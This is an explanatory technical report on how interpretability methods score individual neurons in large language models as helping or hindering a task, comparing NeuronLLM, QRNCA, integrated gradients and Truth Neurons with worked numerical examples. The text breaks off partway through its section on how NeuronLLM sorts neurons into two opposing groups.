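# Neurons that help and neurons that hinder: finding opposing groups in large language models

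## What does it mean for a neuron to help or hinder a task?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Interpretability researchers try to work out how such a network arrives at its output. Much of the time they look for the parts of a model that matter for some ability, such as recalling a fact or writing in a certain language, and usually they look for neurons that support it. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, also looked for neurons that hinder it. Their framework, NeuronLLM, scores neurons for a whole task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. It then selects "good" neurons, which raise the chance of a correct answer, and "bad" neurons, which lower it. Li and colleagues claim that the two groups jointly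 determine how well the model performs.

Calling neurons "good" and "bad" suggests that they come in two kinds. Whether that is true depends on what a neuron computes, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

### From a neuron to a probability

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream. The neurons in this report are the units in the hidden layer of the feed-forward block.

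In older designs a neuron compared the running state with one stored vector. Modern models mostly use gated neurons, which compare it with two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write out what a single gated neuron adds to the running state:

Swish(g · x) × (u · x) × w

Here x is the running state after a rescaling step, and g, u and w are vectors that stay fixed after training. The dot is the dot product, which is large and positive when two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^−z). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, brings large negative numbers close to zero, and turns small negative numbers into slightly negative values, no lower than about −0.28.

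The first two factors multiply to give the neuron's activation, a single number that varies with the input. The last factor, w, is the write vector, which is the same for every input. So a neuron can only add or subtract a multiple of that fixed vector.

This gated form with Swish is called SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it. Llama 2, an older model used in much of the neuron-scoring work, also has gated neurons. Its 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in all (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025, *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*). Li and colleagues intervene on 100 neurons at a time in their main experiments, about 0.03% of that total. Finding them by switching off each neuron in turn would take 352,256 runs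 of the model for each question, which is a good reason to estimate the effects instead.

After the last layer, the model rescales the running state once more and compares it with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, the token's raw score before it is converted to a probability. Because the running state is a sum of many writes, every neuron contributes directly to every logit. Apart from the final rescaling, this contribution is the neuron's activation times the dot product of its write vector with the token's vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

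A neuron's direct share equals its total effect on the answer only if the neuron is in the last layer. A neuron in layer 10 also changes the input to every later block, and those blocks may strengthen its contribution, cancel it or turn it into something else. When researchers call a neuron helpful, they are referring to its total effect, both direct and indirect.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. The model answers with a letter, and only the four letters count as possible answers, as in NeuronLLM's calculation. Suppose also that neurons P and Q are in the last layer, and that we ignore the final rescaling. Neuron P's write vector lines up with the letter A, so each unit of activation adds 0.5 to A's logit. Its activation on this question is 2, so it adds 1. Neuron Q does the same for the letter B with an activation of 3, so it adds 1.5.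 The rest of the model supplies logits of 1 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The totals are 2 for A, 2.5 for B, and 0 for C and D.

Researchers can silence a neuron by setting its activation to zero, or amplify it by multiplying its activation by more than one. Li and colleagues double the activation and call this "exciting" the neuron.

| Intervention | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Probability of B | C and D, each |
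|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.5 | 34.3% | 56.5% | 4.6% |
| Silence P | 1 | 2.5 | 16.1% | 72.1% | 5.9% |
| Double P | 3 | 2.5 | 58.6% | 35.6% | 2.9% |
| Silence Q | 2 | 1 | 61.0% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| Double Q | 2 | 4 | 11.5% | 85.3% | 1.6% |
| Double P, silence Q | 3 | 1 | 81.0% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Silence P, double Q | 1 | 4 | 4.6% | 92.0% | 1.7% |

The model incorrectly picks B when its neurons are left unchanged. Either doubling neuron P's activation or silencing neuron Q corrects the answer, so P helps on this question and Q hinders.

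Q hinders the task without changing the logit of the correct answer. It does so only because the four probabilities must sum to one, so raising B's probability lowers the others. For the same reason, a neuron that added an equal amount to all four logits would not change any line of the table, however active it was.

The table also shows that a neuron can have a clear effect on the probability of the right answer without changing accuracy. Silencing P cuts that probability by more than half, but the model still chooses B, as it did before.

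Intervening on P and Q together also changes performance more than intervening on either alone, even though they work independently, because their contributions add up in the logits. We would therefore expect a larger joint effect even from independent groups of neurons, so it isn't enough to show that two groups interact.

### Three uses of the word "opposing"

Neurons P and Q have opposite effects on whether the model gets the task right. This is the kind of opposition that Li and colleagues mean, and the kind discussed here. Two other kinds appear in the literature, and the three are easy to confuse.

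Some neurons promote particular tokens while others suppress them, but we can tell little from this alone about whether a neuron helps the model answer correctly. A neuron that suppresses the letter B helps on every question whose answer is A, C or D, and hinders when the answer is B.

Write vectors can also point in opposite directions. Anyone can read this opposition off the weights, but for gated neurons it means very little by itself. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both u and w leaves a neuron's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Two neurons with opposite write vectors may therefore have the same effect.

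One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, shows how arbitrary the direction is. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) report that the reverse of its write vector lies closest to the word "again". *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting gated neurons, reports that the write vector itself corresponds to "again". Both descriptions fit the neuron. The sign convention probably changed between the two papers, since the later one prepares the weights before analysing them.

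The relation between u and w within one neuron does not change under the reversal. If they point the same way, the neuron tends to add more of what it detects, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If they point in opposite ways, it tends to remove what it detects, which they call depletion. Across 12 models, they found that enrichment was dominant in the early-middle layers, with a shift towards depletion in the last few. A depletion neuron need not hinder the task just because it works against part of its own input. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that such neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token, but they had not yet tested this by switching the neurons off.

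### Why the sign is not a property of the neuron

When g · x is positive and u · x is negative, the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts its write vector. If neuron Q's activation were −3, with the question and all the other logits unchanged, Q would lower B's logit by 1.5 and the correct answer would have a probability of 73.9%. Silencing Q would reduce that probability to 61.0%, while doubling Q's activation to −6 would raise it to 77.6%. Q would therefore help with the same task, using the same write vector, because its activation changed sign.

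The word "exciting" is slightly misleading, because doubling a negative activation makes the subtraction twice as strong rather than moving the neuron towards its positive side.

Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and counted how often g · x and u · x were positive or negative for each neuron. For the "again" neuron, g · x was positive and u · x negative in 67.7% of cases. Its final activation ranged from −5.12 to 3.48 overall. Its behaviour was clearest in the 17.34% of cases where both numbers were negative. Swish then gives a small negative value, the two negatives multiply to a positive activation of at most 1.58, and the neuron pushes the model towards "again" where that word fits, for instance after "once". A search for the largest activations would have missed this. Doubling the neuron's activation throughout a text would push the model towards "again"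 at some positions and away from it at others. However, Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron because they expected it to be interpretable, so these percentages are not evidence about the average neuron.

Broader evidence comes from *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models use negative values of the gate's input, g · x. The researchers ranked the neurons in each layer by how far the distribution of g · x departed from a bell curve, took roughly the top 1%, and set their negative values to zero. Since Swish of zero is zero, this silences a neuron on tokens where g · x is negative and leaves it unchanged on the rest.

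Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Treating 2% of the neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required 5%. Treating the same number of randomly chosen neurons did far less harm. With the top 1% treated, the models became much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. On eight benchmarks that do not test grammar, Llama's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points on average.

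Kong and colleagues then treated the bottom 40% of Llama's neurons in the ranking, choosing that share to produce the same perplexity. This time grammar stayed largely intact, and the average error on the other benchmarks rose by about 11 points. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the one exception to the pattern.

Their experiment concerns the sign of the gate value, not the sign of the finished activation, so it does not directly prove that negative writes matter. It does show that a neuron can do part of its useful work when its gate value is below zero, and that this work is specific enough that disrupting it harms grammar more than other abilities.

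Whether a neuron helps or hinders depends on the task as well as the input. In LLaMA 2-7B, Li and colleagues selected one set of neurons for commonsense questions (100 good, 400 bad) and another for sentiment (720 good, 480 bad), and used each set to improve performance on its own task. Enhancing the sentiment set raised sentiment accuracy by 10.7% of its starting value and lowered commonsense accuracy by 11.8%. Enhancing the commonsense set raised commonsense accuracy by 10.7% and lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%. These are net effects of several hundred neurons, so they can't be used to identify which individual neurons switched roles. Li and colleagues also found neurons that kept the same sign for more than one task, but a neuron's label for one task is not a reliable guide to its label for another.

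According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a neuron's activation contributes to several features of a model's computation, in ways that depend on context. The same neuron can therefore help with one task and hinder another.

### The analogy with the brain

Li and colleagues take the idea of opposing groups from biology, where it is called functional antagonism. Their main example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement. A direct pathway facilitates an action, an indirect pathway suppresses it, and healthy movement depends on both. The analogy is limited because most biological neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory and do not switch between the two when the animal changes task. *Neurons as Detectors of Coherent Sets in Sensory Dynamics* (2025) describes a related constraint in vision: cells just behind the light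 receptors cannot lower their rate of chemical release below zero, and many of them respond either to brightening or to dimming. A gated neuron in a language model can handle both directions by itself, adding its write vector on one input and subtracting it on the next. The prefrontal cortex, another of Li and colleagues' examples, fits better. It supports logical control but hampers creativity when it is overactive, so whether its activity helps depends on the task.

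## How is each neuron's contribution scored?

Every neuron score requires a target function, which is the output quantity to explain, and a way of estimating how much the neuron changes it. The estimate can take anywhere from one run of the model to hundreds of thousands. The choice of target function adds almost no computation, but it alone can determine whether a neuron counts as helping or hindering.

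For a given question, let a be a neuron's activation and F(a) the target function, for example the probability of the correct answer. F(0) is the function's value when we silence the neuron. The gradient F′(a) is the rate at which F changes as we nudge the activation. A forward pass runs the model once and gives F(a). A backward pass then works back through the layers and gives the gradient for every neuron at once.

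| Score | Formula or procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | a | One forward pass for all neurons |
| Direct ablation | F(a) − F(0) | One forward pass for each neuron |
| Gradient times activation | a × F′(a) | One forward and one backward pass for all neurons |
| Integrated gradients | a × the average of F′ between 0 and a | Typically 16 to 20 backward passes for each path |
| Relevance propagation | a × a gradient with altered rules | One forward and one backward pass for all neurons |
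| Matryoshka attribution | A score learned by gradient descent | 500 to 5,000 training steps for a whole task |

### Activation size, ablation and gradients

Ranking neurons by activation takes little compute, but it ignores the model's output. A very active neuron may write in a direction that hardly affects the answer, or may raise all the options equally. Chen and colleagues used this ranking as a baseline for their own scoring method, query-relevant neuron cluster attribution (QRNCA). In Llama 2-7B, doubling or silencing the most active neurons flipped at most 0.3% of the model's answers, no better than choosing neurons at random. Li, Pang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared the ranking with NeuronLLM. Across three models and four tasks, modifying the most active neurons never moved accuracy in the intended direction by more than 2% of its starting value.

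Direct ablation silences one neuron, reruns the model and records the drop in F. This gives the exact effect of silencing that neuron, but it needs a separate run for every neuron. It can also miss neurons that back each other up. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, silencing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account of n components would have to test every combination, which takes 2^n forward passes.

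Gradient times activation estimates the effect of ablation with a straight-line approximation. If F changes by F′(a) per unit near the actual activation a, removing all a units should change F by about a × F′(a). One backward pass is enough to score every neuron in the model. According to Arora and colleagues, the method dates from 2017, and interpretability researchers later rediscovered it as "attribution patching".

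The estimate is accurate only where F is nearly linear. Neuron P in the earlier worked example had an activation of 2 and raised the correct option's logit by 1. Gradient times activation estimates its effect at 22.5 percentage points, but silencing it lowers the probability by 18.2. The error can be far larger when the model is confident. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the correct option's logit, and all four logits would otherwise be 0. The correct option then has a probability of 99.99%, and a small change in the activation barely changes that probability, so the estimated effect is only 0.14 percentage points. Silencing the neuron would lower the probability to 25%, a drop of 75 points.

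### Why integrated gradients equal the effect of silencing

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by measuring the gradient all the way from zero to the actual activation. With t running from 0 to 1, the score is:

a × ∫₀¹ F′(ta) dt

Write s = ta for the activation at each point on the path. When t increases by dt, s increases by a dt, so we can rewrite the score as:

∫₀ᵃ F′(s) ds = F(a) − F(0)

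By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up all the small changes in F along the path gives the total change. So the integrated gradient along one neuron's own path from zero exactly equals the effect of silencing it, even if its activation is negative. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, 16 in both QRNCA and NeuronLLM. For neuron P, this gives 18.5 points instead of the exact 18.2.

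Integrated gradients save time only when many neurons share an integration path. For a single neuron, 16 backward passes only approximate a number that one extra forward pass would give exactly. But if we scale a whole layer of Llama 2-7B from zero to its actual activations, the same 16 backward passes give scores for all 11,008 neurons in it.

Chen and colleagues write their formula for one neuron at a time, but they almost certainly scaled many neurons together. They report an average of 120 seconds per question, using three prompts and three graphics processors. A separate path for each neuron would have required about 17 million gradient calculations in that time, while one path per layer would have required 1,536, which is feasible.

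Scaling a whole layer at once makes the scores add up to the effect of silencing the entire layer. An individual score no longer equals the effect of silencing that neuron alone, because each gradient comes from a model in which the other neurons in the layer are partly silenced too.

Neurons P and Q score differently under the two methods. Silencing each neuron alone gives P a score of +18.2 percentage points for the correct answer and Q a score of −26.8. Scaling the two together gives P +23.1 and Q −25.4. These last two scores add up to the joint effect of −2.3 points, since the correct answer has a probability of 34.3% with both neurons active and 36.6% with neither.

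Both neurons keep their sign here, but a neuron's sign can also change. Suppose that later layers combine two neurons so that F = a₁ × (a₂ − 0.6), and that both activations are 1. Silencing the first neuron lowers F from 0.4 to 0, so the neuron helps. On the shared path, however, the second neuron's activation averages only 0.5, so the first neuron scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and appears to hinder. Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things. Shared paths have an advantage when neurons back each other up, because they divide the credit between the neurons, whereas silencing one neuron at a time gives both zero.

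Another variant follows a path from one prompt to another instead of starting from zero. A neuron's activation may change unevenly along this path, so the exact method, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. A common shortcut multiplies the average gradient by the overall change in activation. Arora and colleagues found that the two methods agree closely in practice.

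The score covers only the activations along the path used to compute it. If that path runs from zero to a neuron's current activation, the score does not directly measure the effect of doubling that activation.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the output quantity and divides it among the components of each earlier layer in turn. *CRANE* (2026), which uses the method to look for neurons that serve particular languages, states that total relevance must stay the same from one layer to the next. *RelP* (2025) adapts the idea to language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the RelP score has the same form as gradient times activation, using the change in activation between two prompts. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged but alters the rules for the backward pass.

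Ordinary gradients would count a gated neuron's activation twice, which is one reason the method changes them. The activation is the product of two factors. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its ordinary gradient credits 6 to each, for a total of 12. The "half rule" halves both gradients, which brings the total back to 6. Other rules treat parts of the model as constants, such as the divisor in the rescaling step.

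The method takes as little compute as gradient times activation, but its rules are conventions, so a score need not match the effect of silencing the neuron or of any other intervention. Variants differ most in how they treat attention. RelP holds the weights that the model assigns to different positions fixed, so a neuron gets no credit for changing which positions later layers attend to. A variant called AttnLRP passes some credit through those weights.

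### Learning the scores

Matryoshka attribution trains the scores instead of calculating them from a formula. Each component, which may be a neuron, starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method draws a random number k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Each component then contributes a blend of its own activation and the one it has on a contrasting prompt with a different answer. A higher weight keeps more of its own activation. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. Because k keeps changing, the same ranking has to work for small and large sets of components, with each set nested in the next like a Russian doll.

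Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which checks how well a model performs when only its top-ranked components keep their own activations. For connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the method scored 5.6 on average and the runner-up scored 1.95. The method also led on the benchmark's main measure for neurons. On a second measure, which rewards small sets, it was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

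A score of 5.6 is odd, because reduced models that matched the intact model at every set size would score only about 1. The reduced models must have favoured the right answer much more strongly than the intact model did. Arora and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the measure, which does not limit how far a reduced model can exceed the intact one. The high score also suggests that some of the replaced components had been making the intact model favour the right answer less, at least compared with their replacements.

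Unfortunately, we cannot identify those components from the learned scores, because zero has no special meaning. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Arora and colleagues show that after one step of plain gradient descent, a component's expected score is a form of integrated gradient minus the average over all components. A negative score therefore means "below average", and a neuron that helps only slightly can receive one. The method ranks components but provides no threshold that separates helping from hindering. It also needs pairs of contrasting prompts, which are not available for every task.

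### Which probability should the score explain?

QRNCA builds on Knowledge Neurons, a method Dai and colleagues published in 2022. They used integrated gradients to look for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. According to Chen and colleagues, the target function was the probability, over the whole vocabulary, of the correct word in a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of ___". QRNCA keeps this target for newer models but uses multiple-choice questions, so the correct word becomes the letter of the correct answer.

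Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, gave the model one true and one false answer, labelled A and B. They scored each neuron once for the true answer's letter and once for the false one's, then subtracted the second score from the first. Li, Pang and colleagues compared this method with NeuronLLM on questions with four options, so they subtracted the average score for the three wrong letters. NeuronLLM uses the probability the model gives the correct letter, divided by the total probability it gives all four letters.

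These targets can give different scores to even a very simple neuron. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct letter A, 0.10 to B, 0.05 each to C and D, and 0.50 to all other tokens combined. Each unit of the neuron's activation adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's, and doesn't change the other logits.

The derivative of the softmax function tells us what happens to each probability. If a neuron adds dᵢ to the logit of token i, then that token's probability pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ × (dᵢ − d̄). Here d̄ is the average of all the d values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A token therefore gains only if the neuron raises its logit by more than this average. In our case d̄ = 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.60, which gives:

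- A: 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = +0.12
- B: 0.10 × (3 − 0.60) = +0.24
- C and D: 0.05 × (0 − 0.60) = −0.03 each
- everything else: 0.50 × (0 − 0.60) = −0.30

With the whole-vocabulary target, the gradient is +0.12, so the neuron helps. The average change for the wrong letters is (0.24 − 0.03 − 0.03) / 3 = 0.06. Subtracting this from A's gradient leaves +0.06, so the neuron still helps.

For NeuronLLM's target, we first rescale the four letters' probabilities to add up to one, which gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted average becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, and the gradient is 0.6 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.12. Because the gradient is negative, the neuron now counts as hindering. It raises A's probability, mostly at the expense of tokens that aren't answer options, but it raises B's by more.

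Averaging over the wrong letters hides some of this, because the losses of C and D offset the gain of B. If A and B were the only options, as in the original Truth Neurons method, the gradient would be 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12.

These signs describe a small change in activation. Silencing and doubling are large changes, and they can tell a different story. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0.6:

| Activation | A, whole vocabulary | A minus average wrong letter | A among the four letters | Model's answer |
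|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (silenced) | 21.1% | 16.1 points | 58.6% | A |
| 0.6 (actual) | 30.0% | 23.3 points | 60.0% | A |
| 1.2 (doubled) | 31.2% | 17.8 points | 43.7% | B |

Silencing the neuron lowers all three targets, so integrated gradients from zero would label it as helpful for each one, though by only 1.4 points for the four-letter target. Doubling the neuron makes the model switch to the wrong answer, even though the whole-vocabulary probability of the right answer rises. So a neuron that helps at its current activation can do harm at twice that level. Researchers who double "good" neurons assume this is rare.

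The four-letter target is the closest of the three to what a multiple-choice test measures, and there is some evidence that this matters. Li, Pang and colleagues compared it with QRNCA's target on 300 questions about classifying names. Amplifying the neurons that QRNCA's target selected raised the correct option's probability by an average of 138.9% of its starting value, but also raised the wrong options' by 106.2%. Amplifying NeuronLLM's good neurons raised the correct option's probability by 155.1% and lowered the wrong ones' by 22.9%. The averages probably exaggerate how much QRNCA's target favors wrong options, because an option that starts near zero can multiply many times over and still be unlikely. All three wrong options rose along with the correct one in only 19 of 245 questions with QRNCA's target.

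Silencing QRNCA's neurons gave a clearer result. All four letters lost probability together in 272 of the 300 questions, which means much of the neurons' effect was to make the model answer with a letter at all.

Li, Pang and colleagues also put all three targets through the same selection procedure to isolate the effect of the target function. They then tried to lower the accuracy of Llama 2-7B by intervening on 100 neurons. Accuracy fell by 51.4% of its starting value with the four-letter target, by 39.7% with the correct-minus-average-wrong target and by 35.4% with the whole-vocabulary target. We would expect the four-letter target to have an advantage here, since the test also required the model to choose the right letter from four.

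However, a neuron that raises the logits of A, B, C and D equally gets no credit under the four-letter target. In our example, a neuron that adds 1 to each of these logits has a gradient of +0.15 with the whole-vocabulary target and exactly zero with the four-letter one. Such a neuron would be useful if a model had trouble answering in the required format, but NeuronLLM's score would not reflect this.

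### Removing the neurons that turn up everywhere

Chen and colleagues use QRNCA to look for neurons tied to a particular question. They write each question in three prompts, shuffle the options and add up each neuron's scores. They then divide each sum by the total for all neurons, so that scores are comparable between questions.

A gated neuron's activation is the product of Swish(g · x) and u · x, so either factor can be scaled to compute the score. The paper scales u · x from zero while holding Swish(g · x) fixed, and reports that this finds better neurons than scaling the gate. By the paper's formulas, the two methods should give identical scores, because halving either factor halves the activation. The difference probably comes from an implementation detail, such as scaling g · x before applying Swish.

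High scores alone turned out to be a poor guide, because some neurons scored highly on questions from completely different fields. To discount them, Chen and colleagues first collect a cluster for each question, made up of the neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum. They then multiply each neuron's score by:

log(number of clusters / (number of clusters containing the neuron + 1))

Search engines use a similar formula to give common words less weight. With 552 questions, the formula multiplies the score of a neuron in 5 clusters by 4.5 and the score of a neuron in half the clusters by 0.7. Chen and colleagues keep the top 20 neurons for each question and remove any that appear in more than 30% of clusters. Many of these "common neurons" promote punctuation, everyday words or option letters. Removing them leaves about 13 neurons per question for school subjects and 15 for questions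 in different languages.

Chen and colleagues tested the neurons selected for each question by doubling or silencing them and measuring how much the correct answer's probability changed. They then divided that change by the change for unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means the neurons affect unrelated questions just as much.

| Method (Llama 2-7B) | Doubled, subjects | Doubled, languages | Silenced, subjects | Silenced, languages |
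|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge Neurons, adapted | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| QRNCA without down-weighting | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA with common neurons kept | 2.8 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| QRNCA | 4.4 | 41.2 | 5.6 | 36.0 |

Both ways of dealing with recurring neurons clearly help, mostly by improving selectivity. On the language questions, doubling QRNCA's neurons flipped 16.6% of answers, and doubling those from the adapted Knowledge Neurons method flipped 14.3%. That difference is small compared with the gap between their ratios, 41.2 and 6.7. A ratio can also be high because the change on unrelated questions is close to zero. On the subject questions, the flip rates differed much more, at 12.6% and 1.4%.

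This design suits the study of individual facts but not of whole tasks. A task-level method should find neurons that contribute to every sentiment question, but QRNCA would lower their scores because they recur. NeuronLLM instead sums scores over the examples of a task.

### Truth Neurons and the drop below chance

Truth Neurons also looks for recurring neurons, in this case for truthfulness. Li, Cao and colleagues used the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Unlike most of the work discussed here, their study covers units in both the attention and feed-forward blocks.

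They distinguish four cases by the signs of a neuron's two scores:

| Score for the true answer | Score for the false answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | A clear truth neuron |
| Negative | Positive | Favours the false answer |
| Positive | Positive | Depends on which score is larger |
| Negative | Negative | Depends on which score is more negative |

If A and B are the only options, the neuron in our softmax example belongs in the third row, because it raises the probability of both answers but raises the wrong one more. Neurons in the second row are candidates for a hindering group, but Li, Cao and colleagues tested only for positive differences and discarded the rest.

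Before scoring, the researchers removed every question that the model got wrong. They kept neurons that ranked among the strongest on at least 40% of the remaining examples. They selected neurons on one half of the data and used a t-test on the other half to check whether each neuron's average difference was above zero, because a neuron picked for its high scores will tend to look significant on the examples used to pick it. They also made the t-test stricter with a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings when researchers run many tests.

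They then silenced the selected neurons in six models. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after. Random guessing would score 50% on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, which had two answer options per question here, and 25% on MMLU, which has four.

| Model | Neurons silenced | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 → 58.59 | 63.51 → 62.90 | 62.10 → 62.70 |
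| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 → 49.90 | 58.60 → 55.16 | 51.87 → 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 → 49.38 | 60.07 → 59.46 | 50.81 → 28.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 → 43.31 | 70.15 → 62.41 | 61.29 → 53.85 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06 → 50.04 | 63.39 → 52.09 | 45.21 → 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 → 49.35 | 59.09 → 49.88 | 58.68 → 55.73 |

Silencing the same number of random neurons moved TruthfulQA accuracy by less than 0.7 points in every model, so the selected neurons matter. The size of the drops is harder to interpret because Li, Cao and colleagues tuned the cut-off for a "strong" score separately for each model, until silencing made a noticeable difference while the model could still follow instructions. The cut-offs ranged from 1% to 25% of the maximum score. Splitting the data protects the t-test but not the accuracy figures, because the researchers had already tuned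 the selection to produce a drop. The results on TriviaQA and MMLU are better evidence, since the researchers used neither dataset to choose the neurons.

OLMo-2-7B scored 50.76% before the intervention, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Silencing its 655 neurons lowered its TruthfulQA score by little more than a point but brought its MMLU score down almost to chance, so those neurons may have more to do with choosing among four letters than with truth.

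The most striking result was for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell from 62.15% to 43.31% when Li, Cao and colleagues silenced just 37 neurons. If those neurons had only supplied knowledge, silencing them should have left the model guessing, with a score of around 50%. With 790 questions, 43% is too far below that to be bad luck. The researchers also shuffled the order of the answers, so a habit of always choosing A cannot explain the low score.

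One explanation is that the rest of the model makes the false answers more likely. Many people believe TruthfulQA's falsehoods, so a model trained on human writing has probably learned them. The 37 neurons might normally counteract that influence. If so, the result would be evidence of opposing influences inside the model, even though the method does not search for hindering neurons.

The other explanation is that the damaged model sometimes gave neither letter. If the test counted those responses as wrong, accuracy could fall below 50% without the model preferring falsehoods. The TriviaQA result fits both explanations. On TriviaQA, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options directly, which rules out non-answers, and the model scored 62.41%, well above chance. But GPT-4.1 wrote TriviaQA's false answers to sound plausible, so the model may not have learned them in training.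 Making the same comparison on TruthfulQA would help distinguish between the two explanations.

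## How does NeuronLLM sort neurons into two opposing groups?

NeuronLLM keeps neurons from both ends of its ranking, whereas Truth Neurons discards those with negative scores. Li, Pang and colleagues build the ranking from five questions per task. They turn each question into three prompts, score every feed-forward neuron on each prompt and combine the scores. The 100 highest-scoring neurons become the "good" group and the 100 lowest-scoring become the "bad" group.

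### From one question to three prompts

Each prompt starts with a role for the model, such as "an excellent linguist", and a description of the task. It then gives an instruction to answer with a letter and no explanation, one solved example, and the question with four options. In one prompt, the model has to classify "Sandy Koufax", in a sentence about the 1963 baseball World Series, as an organization, product, event or person. The prompt ends with "Correct answer:", so the next token should be a letter.

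The researchers ask each question three times with the options in a different order, because a model can pick the right letter by luck. If the model tends to answer D and the correct answer is D, the neurons behind that tendency look helpful. They should no longer look helpful when the correct answer moves to another letter.

Models are often biased towards certain letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-30B samples of 1,000 questions in which each letter was correct 250 times. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. The favoured letters varied across the 20 models tested but were fairly similar across subjects within one model. Solved examples could also change the bias. LLaMA-30B avoided C with no examples and favoured it with five.

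Individual neurons can also promote a particular letter. Chen and colleagues found common neurons near the end of Llama 2-7B, and some of them promote "B" or "C".

### What the shuffling leaves in

Three versions of a four-option question are too few to cancel a letter preference, because each option misses at least one letter. Zheng and colleagues rotate the options through all four positions, so that each option appears once with each letter.

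Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% and each wrong option 20%, whatever their letters. A neuron raises the logit of D by 1 per unit of activation and has nothing to do with the content of the question. By the softmax rule from the previous section, it changes the correct option's probability at these rates:

- when D is the correct letter: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.24
- when D is a wrong letter: −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08

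Over four rotations the total is 0.24 − 3 × 0.08 = 0, so the neuron gets no credit. With only three rotations, the total depends on which one we leave out. If we leave out one where D is wrong, the total is 0.24 − 2 × 0.08 = +0.08 and the neuron seems to help. If we leave out the one where D is correct, the total is −3 × 0.08 = −0.24 and the neuron seems to hinder.

If one letter is left out at random for each of the five questions, there is a 24% chance that D is never left out, and the neuron would then seem to help on all five. Purely random shuffles could be more uneven, with some letter correct in at least seven of the 15 prompts about 23% of the time.

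Shuffling also doesn't control for the content of the answers. In the Sandy Koufax prompt, the answer to both the solved example and the question is "person", so a neuron that makes the model repeat "person" would help in all three versions, wherever the option appeared. The entity task has eight possible types, so with five questions, at least three types are never the correct answer. If several of the five answers are "person", neurons that favour people over other entities may look like neurons for recognising entities in general.

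### Scoring a neuron on one question

For each version, NeuronLLM computes an integrated-gradients score with the four-letter target. It then adds the three scores to get the example score, ES:

ES(n) = Σₜ (aₜ / 16) × Σₖ P′ₜ(k × aₜ / 16)

Here t runs over the three versions and k over the 16 steps. aₜ is the neuron's activation on version t, and P′ₜ is the gradient of the target.

Li, Pang and colleagues call their method additive cross-entropy, or ACE. Despite its name, the method uses the correct option's probability, not the logarithm of that probability. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm, and they raise e to the power of minus the cross-entropy to get the probability back.

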